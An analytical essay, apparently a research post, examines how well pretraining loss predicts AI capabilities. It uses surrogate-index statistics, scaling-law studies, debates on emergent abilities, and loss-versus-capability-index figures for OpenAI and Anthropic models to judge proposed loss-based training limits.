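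This is a serious problem for capabilities that no model has yet. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

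Inconsistent measurement can distort a forecast just as much. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 820. One tokeniser splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, so the losses per token are 0.82 and 0.656. The invented link function then gives the first model a 12% chance of passing and the second more than 99.9%. Davidmanheim believes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

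### A small error in loss is a large error in risk

Suppose a developer plans a model with a predicted loss of 0.82. The invented link function gives the model a 12% chance of passing the test, but the developer doesn't know either the loss or the threshold exactly.

| Assumption | Loss | Threshold | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 0.82 | 0.80 | 12% |
| Loss turns out 0.01 higher | 0.83 | 0.80 | 5% |
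| Loss turns out 0.01 lower | 0.81 | 0.80 | 27% |
| True threshold is 0.02 lower | 0.82 | 0.78 | 2% |
| True threshold is 0.02 higher | 0.82 | 0.82 | 50% |

An error of 0.01 in the loss still leaves a range from 5% to 27%, even though an error that small, about 1% of the loss, would be a good result for a scaling law. The threshold matters more here, and it is probably harder to estimate than the loss because it depends on capability tests of a limited number of models.

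The central forecast is also misleading on its own. Suppose the two errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. Averaging the chance of passing over all combinations of errors gives 24%, twice the central forecast of 12%. The average is higher because the curve is S-shaped, so an error in one direction from 12% can add far more to the probability than an equal error in the other can remove. A forecaster who puts a best guess for the loss into a best guess for the curve will therefore tend to understate a low risk.

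The steepness of the curve is also uncertain. The central forecast would be 27% if the 100 in the formula were 50, and 2% if it were 200.

Estimating such a curve takes many examples. Schultzberg simulated a release gate that was meant to ensure that at most 5% of released changes failed to help. With a trial-level R² of 0.6, developers who had 100 past changes to learn from set the gate too leniently to meet that target 20% of the time, and those who had 400 did so 6% of the time. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI's published series has 13 models, which differ in much more than their loss. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that OpenAI admits having only a small amount of held-out data, so the individual losses may be noisy too.

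### Combining loss with other measurements

A forecaster doesn't have to rely on loss alone. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating the long-run effects of social programmes from several early measurements. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the programme and the early measurements, but not the long-run outcome. The second covers other people and records their early measurements and long-run outcomes, but not who received the programme.

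Researchers use the second dataset to learn how to predict the outcome from the early measurements. They then calculate this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point in maths is associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a 0.5 percentage point increase. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2 percentage points. Researchers estimate such weights from data, so they don't have to decide for themselves how much each exam matters.

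A loss forecast has the same structure. The developer knows both loss and capability for older models, but only loss for the new one. The link function is a surrogate index with one input. The forecaster could add other inputs, such as the planned amount of reinforcement learning, the loss on specialist texts, or scores on easier tests from the same field.

Extra measurements help most when a treatment works through several routes. Athey and colleagues give the example of an education programme that raises wages through maths, language and social skills, so any single score would miss part of the effect. In another of their examples, clicks predict purchases if past advertisements were informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also recording how long visitors stay on the website would reduce the error in predicting purchases. Similarly,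 an easy hacking test could help expose a training change that lowered the loss on code without making the model better at finding security flaws.

### What the index assumes

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states the method's three assumptions. First, treatment must be as good as random, at least among people with the same background. Second, once the early measurements are known, knowing the treatment must not help predict the outcome. Third, the two datasets must be comparable.

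Comparability requires that people with the same early measurements and background have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets, and that every combination of those characteristics in the experiment also be possible in the other dataset. In a loss forecast, the first requirement is the stability condition and the second is the range condition. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates assumed comparability without saying so.

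Adding inputs to the forecast makes screening off more plausible but makes the range condition harder to meet. Forecasters might have seen a new model's loss and its amount of reinforcement learning separately in earlier models, but never together in one model.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* is mainly about another weakness, unobserved confounding. In AI, the research team's skill is an obvious possible confounder. A strong team may reach a lower loss and also get more out of post-training, so a curve fitted to its models could overestimate what a weaker team would achieve at the same loss.

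Athey and colleagues worked out how much error each violation causes. If the treatment changes the outcome by at most some amount c among people with the same early measurements, incomplete screening off can shift the estimated effect by at most c. If a recipe change is estimated from loss to add 12 percentage points to the risk, and c is 10 points, the true increase is between 2 and 22 points. If the outcome is unbounded and nobody can put a bound on c, the true effect could be any size, in either direction.

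When the two datasets are not comparable, the error is still small if the treatment barely affects the early measurements. That should reassure a developer comparing two recipes with similar losses, but it doesn't help with a limit, which requires knowing the level of risk and not just the difference between the recipes.

### How well the index worked for job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job programme for people on welfare. The Riverside experiment had 4,405 people in the treated group and 1,040 in the control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the long-run results from Riverside and tried to predict them, using data on 13,725 people from three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment.

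| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index was close to the true figure, whereas assuming that the early effect would last would have predicted nearly twice the real benefit. With three quarters or fewer, the index was too low, and a test using the real outcomes showed that the early data did not fully account for the programme's effect on them.

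*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing policies directly by their short-term revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice.

Both cases were easier than forecasting dangerous capability from loss, because early employment is part of the nine-year average it predicts, and early revenue is part of later revenue. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that companies call the simplest version of this an "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric. A hacking score from an early version of a model would be an autosurrogate for its final hacking score, but pretraining loss would not be, because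 it is a different metric.

### Why the loss data cannot validate the forecast

Athey and colleagues prove that when one dataset lacks outcomes and the other lacks treatments, the data cannot show whether the three assumptions are true. They could test their own assumptions only because they had the real nine-year outcomes from Riverside. Likewise, a developer cannot learn whether the old link function applies to a new recipe by collecting more losses or measuring them more precisely. That requires testing models made with the new recipe for the capability itself.

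*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between assumptions that researchers can check from conversations alone, such as whether test questions resemble real patients' questions, and those they can check only by recording what happens to people afterwards.

In one re-analysed trial, language models identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy from complete descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% with questions written by patients, to 64% in longer conversations, and to 34% when real people used the models to reach their own conclusions. Better benchmarks could have revealed the first 31 points of that drop, but the last 30 depended on how people used the answers.

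The fix for loss would be a library like the one Athey and colleagues propose, where researchers record which early measurements have successfully predicted which outcomes.

### Does a forecast need conditions this strict?

Screening off is a causal requirement, and a forecast may not have to meet it because it only has to predict. Schultzberg proved that a surrogate can predict effects perfectly across experiments even when the Prentice criteria fail within every one of them. If developers have always increased reinforcement learning as they lowered loss, then loss will predict the combined result of both, even though it doesn't measure reinforcement learning.

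This works only while loss and capability keep moving together. If a developer stops pretraining larger models and spends the money on reinforcement learning instead, pretraining loss and the forecast stay the same, but capability may rise. Predicting from loss when it doesn't screen off other influences on capability is therefore reasonable for the next model in a familiar series. It is weakest for setting a loss-based limit, because the limit gives developers a reason to change their mix of training methods.

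It is also possible to argue that a warning can tolerate false alarms. Suppose that responding to a warning removes the harm, that a needless response costs F, and that missing a real danger costs M. Responding is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as running a needless round of safety tests, the developer should run the tests whenever the risk is above 5%. The 12% forecast and the 24% average that allows for errors are both well above that, so a rough forecast can justify extra testing. Halting development needlessly is much worse than running a needless round of tests, so the decision to halt needs a higher probability and hence a more accurate forecast.

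But this argument applies only to errors that make the forecast too high. When reinforcement learning improves a model without changing its loss, a curve fitted to older models makes the forecast too low, and the developer misses a danger. The developer could compensate by lowering the alarm threshold, but it would need to test some of the models whose losses look safe to know how far to lower it.

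## How well does loss predict scores on ordinary tasks?

Before relying on loss to forecast dangerous capabilities, a forecaster can test how well it predicts scores on ordinary tasks such as school exams, trivia questions and short programming exercises. These tasks are safe and take little compute, so researchers can run them on dozens of models. That gives them enough data to check whether the training recipe helps predict scores once loss is known, and whether a fitted curve still predicts scores at losses outside the range used to fit it. Most of the studies date from 2023 to 2025 and used models that are tiny by current standards, on benchmarks that leading models now find easy. They are still informative because they show how scores changed with loss when the tasks were hard for models.

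### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether model size and the amount of training text help predict scores once loss is known. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, with the same tokeniser and nearly the same design, and saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. When they scored the copies on 12 tests and plotted score against loss, all three models followed the same curve, so a small model did as well as a large one that had reached the same loss on less text.

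On trivia and commonsense questions, the correlation between loss and score was about −0.99. It was weaker, from −0.83 to −0.90, on four harder tests. These were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. On MMLU, the models scored about 25%, no better than guessing among four options, until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. The threshold was almost the same on the other three tests.

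Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. These models followed the same curves on the eight easier tests but scored close to chance on the four harder ones. A forecaster with only these models could have fitted good link functions for the eight easier tests, but not for the four harder ones.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to that tokeniser and mixture of text, so it can't be compared with the losses of around 0.7 that OpenAI has published. Du and colleagues didn't vary the optimiser, and tested other designs only by looking at two families of public models. They read the values for one of these, Meta's LLaMA, off published charts. Most points again followed a single curve, but early in training the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss.

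### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They proposed this link function for the share of questions that a model gets wrong, averaged over many tasks:

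average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and researchers estimate ε, k and γ from data. Each equal reduction in loss lowers the error by more than the last. For example, with the invented values ε = 0.9, k = 2 and γ = 0.7, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 reduces the error from 66% to 55%, and lowering it further to 2.0 reduces the error to 41%.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the curve to small training runs and used it to predict the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that needed 20 times as much compute. The table shows how far off the predictions were in relative terms, so predicting an error rate of 22% when the true rate was 20% would count as 10%.

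| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

The average score across tasks is much easier to predict than the score on a single task because prediction errors on different tasks partly cancel. This helps a developer who wants a generally better model, but does little for someone worried about one particular skill.

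Two choices also made the average look more predictable than it might otherwise have been. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had beaten chance by 10 points, which excluded tasks that only larger models can do. The forecast also relied heavily on including one relatively large model in the fit. Without it, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

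Both of these studies compared models that one team had trained in similar ways. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models from many developers. To compare them fairly, they measured bits per character on text more recent than the models' training data. Like bits per byte, this measure corrects for the tokeniser. They used web pages for knowledge, code for programming and research papers for maths. The correlation between bits per character and the average score on 12 benchmarks was −0.93, and a straight line typically missed a model's score by 3.1 percentage points.

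The choice of text used to measure loss mattered a lot. The relationship was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared maths scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code.

Some developers' models also scored higher than their loss implied. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models were well above the line in maths, and a check suggested that their training data had included practice problems and some test questions from two of the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues left them out of the maths fit. DeepSeek's coding models were also consistently above the line, perhaps because DeepSeek had trained them on similar tasks. Excluding such models makes sense when measuring general ability, but a forecaster can't exclude them, because the next model may also have had practice that barely affects its loss.

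Ivanov's 2026 comparison of 19 open-weight models found that newer models score higher than older ones with the same loss, so the strong correlation doesn't guarantee that the relationship between loss and scores will stay the same.

### Forecasting a large model from small ones

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts. In one, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code shortly after training began, without using any partial results. It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

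The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises that a program can mark. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before it began. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly with compute than the pass rate itself, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

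OpenAI restricted the forecast because a small model that never solves a problem has no measurable pass rate to extrapolate from. But those are the problems for which a forecaster most needs a warning. The method also predicts pass rate directly from compute, so its success is evidence that some abilities are predictable, but not that loss is a good surrogate for them.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast of the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Meta first trained small models and fitted a line relating their compute to their loss on the test's correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the test score. To extend the curve's range, Meta included its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones. The largest Llama 3 model used several thousand times as much compute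 as any of the small models, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

This loss is a much closer surrogate than pretraining loss, because Meta measured how well a model predicted the right answers to the test, whereas pretraining loss is an average over a huge variety of text. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), by Bhagia and colleagues, also uses this kind of loss. It proposes training a "ladder" of small models of increasing size to predict how a large one will perform. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report that the ladders fit well on tests in which a model ranks given answers. They add that it is not obvious which loss to use when a model has to write a program or produce an exact answer.

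Krajewski and colleagues argue that forecasters should skip loss altogether. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and predicted accuracy from compute with this formula:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

C is the training compute, A and α are constants for each benchmark, and the accuracy is corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. The curve was fitted to smaller runs and tested on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct forecasts were off by an average of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves fitted the smaller runs well, but a small error in the predicted loss became a larger one in the predicted score. The direct method's advantage may be smaller than this, since its average error was 4.7% in another comparison in the same paper.

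This result is weaker evidence against using loss than it seems. When the recipe is fixed, compute largely determines loss, so forecasting through loss adds a source of error but no information. Loss should be more useful when recipes differ, because the same compute can then produce models of different quality. For example, when Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and maths dropped to chance.

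### A trend that reversed

OpenAI also reported a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The model reads about a bet and has to decide whether taking it was a good decision.

Suppose someone has a 5% chance of winning $100 and a 95% chance of losing $50. The bet loses $42.50 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the person wins. The prompt first gives several solved examples in which the good bets win and the bad bets lose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these examples have correct answers but are misleading, because a model could get them all right by looking only at the result. The test question then describes a bet whose result doesn't match its odds.

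Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, perhaps because they were better at picking up the misleading pattern. GPT-4 reversed the trend. A curve fitted to the earlier models would have predicted an even worse score for a larger model with lower loss.

### Most single tasks do not follow a smooth curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data by how scores changed as loss fell. They found six patterns.

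| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls | Consequence for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves smoothly, close to a straight line once the loss is transformed | Extending the line is reasonable |
| Inverse | It gets worse | The trend may later reverse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction | The line has the wrong slope on one side of the turn |
| Noisy | It tends to improve, but erratically | The margin of error is wide |
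| Trendless | It shows no clear change | There is nothing to extend |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then climbs steeply | The flat part doesn't reveal where the climb begins |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. That share would probably differ for other models and tasks. Most of these models had well under a billion parameters, and some tasks may have looked trendless because they were too hard for every model.

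The same task can also fall into different categories in different teams' data. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with those of another team that had used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first team's data but improved smoothly in the second's. The teams had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second team's data showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

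A more serious problem arises when a developer uses loss to compare training recipes. Lourie and colleagues compared the scores of models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama at a given loss, measuring loss first on held-out text from C4 and then on code in 100 programming languages. The table shows which models scored higher under each measure.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
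|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | Models trained on C4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | Models trained on RedPajama | Models trained on C4 |

C4 is mostly English prose, while RedPajama also includes source code, so a model trained on C4 tends to predict code badly for its general level of ability. If it still matches a RedPajama model's loss on code, it is probably better at English, which would explain why it scores higher. Scores therefore still depend on training data even when loss is equal, and the developer's choice of held-out text affects how large the difference is and even which model scores higher.

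### Why a smooth loss can produce an uneven score

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* catalogues the irregular patterns without explaining them. For multiple-choice tests, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* identifies one cause by following the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
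2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed answers, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

The first two steps depend only on the correct answer, but the last two also depend on the wrong ones. In this invented example, a model improves on a four-option question, but its answer still changes from right to wrong.

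| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Correct answer's share | 45% | 38% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model has improved by learning that two of the answers are plausible, but it rates the wrong one as more likely. It gives the correct answer a higher probability than the smaller model did, which lowers its pretraining loss but doesn't raise its test score.

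To measure the effect, the researchers tested five model families on a dozen benchmarks and calculated how strongly the result on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log-probability of the correct answer. That fell to 40% when they used the correct answer's share of the probability across the answer choices, and correlations were weaker still when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

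Using more questions doesn't remove this problem. Random measurement errors cancel in a large sample, but extra probability on a wrong answer changes the result only if that answer becomes more likely than the correct one. To predict the score, a forecaster must know how much probability the model will assign to each wrong answer on each question. The probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, which might help, but for any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

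This study also started from the loss on each question's own answer. A forecast from pretraining loss must first estimate that loss from the average loss over general text, which can introduce further error.

### Are sudden jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By definition, nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' results. This worried people who forecast AI risks, because a dangerous skill might appear in the same way.

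In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the task. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, passes with probability p^20.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
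|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

The model improves steadily, but the last column alone shows almost no improvement and then a rapid rise. On this view, a finer measure would have shown the progress all along.

Du and colleagues checked whether finer measures removed the jumps they had found at a loss of 2.2. On MMLU and the Chinese exam, they used the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving each of the four options a 25% chance. A model that guesses very confidently scores worse than 0.75, so its score can improve just because it becomes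 less confident, without learning any answers.

Both sides may be right, but about different tasks. Requiring a long, exact answer can make steady progress look sudden, but Du and colleagues used multiple-choice exams, so that explanation doesn't apply there. Lourie and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that changing the measure removes some jumps but not others.

If the jump comes from the scoring, a finer measure can give forecasters early warning, though converting it back into a pass rate magnifies errors. In the example above, raising the chance of getting each token right from 90% to 92% raises the chance of a correct answer from 12% to 19%. If there is a real threshold, the finer measure also stays flat below it, so testing weaker models more carefully won't show how close the threshold is.

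### Does averaging the loss discard useful information?

Most of these methods reduce a model's predictions to a single average loss, which can be the same for very different models. Suppose model A gives each of two correct tokens a probability of 50%, while model B gives the first token 100% and the second 25%. Both models have an average loss of 0.69. If the first token is a comma and the second is the answer to a sum, model A is better at arithmetic.

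In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast the scores of language models that are still in training, without averaging the loss or assuming that scores follow a particular curve. Its inputs are the probability that the language model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text and the model's scores so far. They trained it on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks.

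Given the scores from the first 20% of a new training run, NeuNeu predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. That was 44% lower than the 3.56 points for a standard S-shaped curve fitted to average loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve an advantage by supplying the true loss at every later stage. NeuNeu also picked the better of two competing models 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the curve. It gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

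Comparisons with simpler versions show where the improvement came from. They use unweighted averages over the ten tests for which Hu and colleagues report separate results, counting MMLU as one test.

| What the forecast uses | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the average score of earlier models on the same task | 5.5 |
| True average loss, with an S-shaped curve | 3.6 |
| Early scores and the average probability of the held-out tokens | 2.8 |
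| Early scores alone | 2.1 |
| Early scores and the probability of every token (NeuNeu) | 1.8 |

A model's early scores predicted its later scores better than its exact future loss did. Giving NeuNeu an average along with the early scores made its forecasts worse, but giving it the individual probabilities instead made them better. Much of NeuNeu's advantage therefore comes from an autosurrogate, an early value of the same measurement it predicts.

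The S-shaped curve's error was around four times as large for two new model families, one with a different architecture, as for new runs of models like those it was fitted to. NeuNeu had the lowest error in both cases, but forecasters can't use it before training begins because it needs scores from the first fifth of the run.

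## Which changes raise capability while leaving loss the same?

Most of the studies of small models scored them straight after pretraining. The models people use have also had reinforcement learning, and many reason at length before they answer. Pretraining loss can't reflect either change, so a forecaster needs to know how much capability these changes add.

Kaplan's post of 4 December 2026 allows a rough estimate because it gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, for models with public losses. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, transcribes the figures.

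### Same loss, different scores

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

These losses are only comparable within each company.

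If loss captured every effect of the training recipe on capability, models with the same loss would have the same expected capability. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. That is about three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public version of the index. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the public index's 90% interval for GPT-4 is only nine points wide. Error could well explain the 2.9-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored 7.6 points higher than 3.6.

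Ranking these models by loss also puts some of them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points lower than o3.

Scores can rise substantially while loss stays roughly the same. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. It scores about 159 on the public index, 22 points above GPT-4.5's AECI score. The two indices aren't identical, but a discrepancy of a couple of points would be small compared with that gap. The blog concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

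### How much of o3's gain does loss explain?

The proportion explained, which Freedman and colleagues proposed for drug trials, can be used to measure how much of a capability gain lower loss accounts for. Here the "treatment" is everything OpenAI did differently between GPT-4o and o3, and its effect is 149 − 127 = 22 points. To adjust for loss, we subtract the part of the gain that o3's slightly lower loss would have produced by itself.

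GPT-4.5 gives an idea of what a lower loss is worth, because it was mainly a larger pretraining run and not a reasoning model. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, o3's drop of 0.002 is worth 10 × 0.002/0.028, or about 0.7 points. The other 21.3 points came from somewhere else, so:

proportion explained = 1 − 21.3/22 = 3%

One pair of models is a poor basis for a slope, but the answer hardly depends on that pair. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761 and scores 176.4. If we credit its entire lead over GPT-4o to loss, the slope is almost the same, and loss again explains 3% of o3's gain. GPT-4.5 may also have scored lower than it could have. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) says OpenAI probably didn't apply reinforcement learning to it very effectively, because of its size. If better post-training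 had doubled GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o, loss would explain 6% of o3's gain. For loss to explain half, GPT-4.5 would have had to beat GPT-4o by 154 points.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Each recipe has only one model, so nobody can calculate a standard error. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which is another reason to compare models only within a company. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, states that the index can use any subset of the benchmarks, so two models' scores may come from different tests.

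The low figure is also partly built into the measurement. Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning starts, so neither that training nor any other later change can affect it, though loss may still help predict how capable the final model will be. The figures also show that the gain not reflected in loss was larger than the gain from building GPT-4.5.

Loss explains more than 3% of the capability gain in an ordinary year of progress. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same loss gain 6.9 points a year. This estimate covers only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-off switch to reasoning. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the yearly gain remained with loss held fixed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), and loss explains about half. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models.

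These results fit well with Prentice's point that a surrogate is valid only for named treatments. Loss reflected almost none of the capability gain from the switch to reasoning, but about half of the improvement that followed among open-weight models.

### Anthropic's 2026 models

The same post also contains evidence much more favorable to using loss as a stand-in for capability. Across seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, including three that the company hasn't released, lower loss went with higher scores.

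| Month in 2026 | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| August | Internal model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| September | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| September | Internal model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and score is −0.95, and on the best-fitting line each 0.01 decrease in loss corresponds to a 5.6-point increase in score. A forecaster who saw only this table might think loss was an excellent surrogate.

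However, the correlation between score and month is 0.96, so the month predicts the score just as well as loss does. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same few months will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. Anthropic was presumably improving its pretraining and its reinforcement learning at the same time, so later models would have benefited from both. Scores would then have risen as loss fell even if reinforcement learning had caused the entire increase.

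Comparing models from the same month removes most of the time trend. In August, the model with the lower loss scored 1.2 points higher, and its loss was 0.010 lower. In September, the model with the lowest loss scored 4.4 points higher than the one with the highest, and its loss was 0.012 lower. A single slope fitted within both months is about 2.7 points per 0.01 of loss, compared with the original 5.6. Lower loss still goes with higher scores, but the shared trend made the relationship look about twice as steep. This estimate is rough because there are only five models, and they may also differ in their post-training.

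The line also fails for older models. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, it predicts a score of about 155, but the three Claude Sonnet models with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. A link function fitted to Anthropic's recent models would have badly overestimated the scores of its 2024 models, and one fitted to the 2024 models would presumably have underestimated the scores of the recent ones.

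OpenAI's figures suggest that the capability gained from a given drop in loss is changing there too. Cotra and Denain calculated that its loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but 机器之心 reports that improvement in its scores on the public index has not sped up as much.

Kaplan still considers loss a much better guide to capability than a training run's total compute, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. That position is reasonable, but even if loss is the best single measure available from pretraining, it can still not reflect most of what happens afterwards.

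### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raise scores

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. A program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. Over many thousands of problems, this strengthens habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation or giving up on an approach that isn't working.

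Longer reasoning works differently, because a model that has to answer immediately can do very little computation on the problem. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use the result of each step in the next one, so it can solve problems that are too long to solve in one step.

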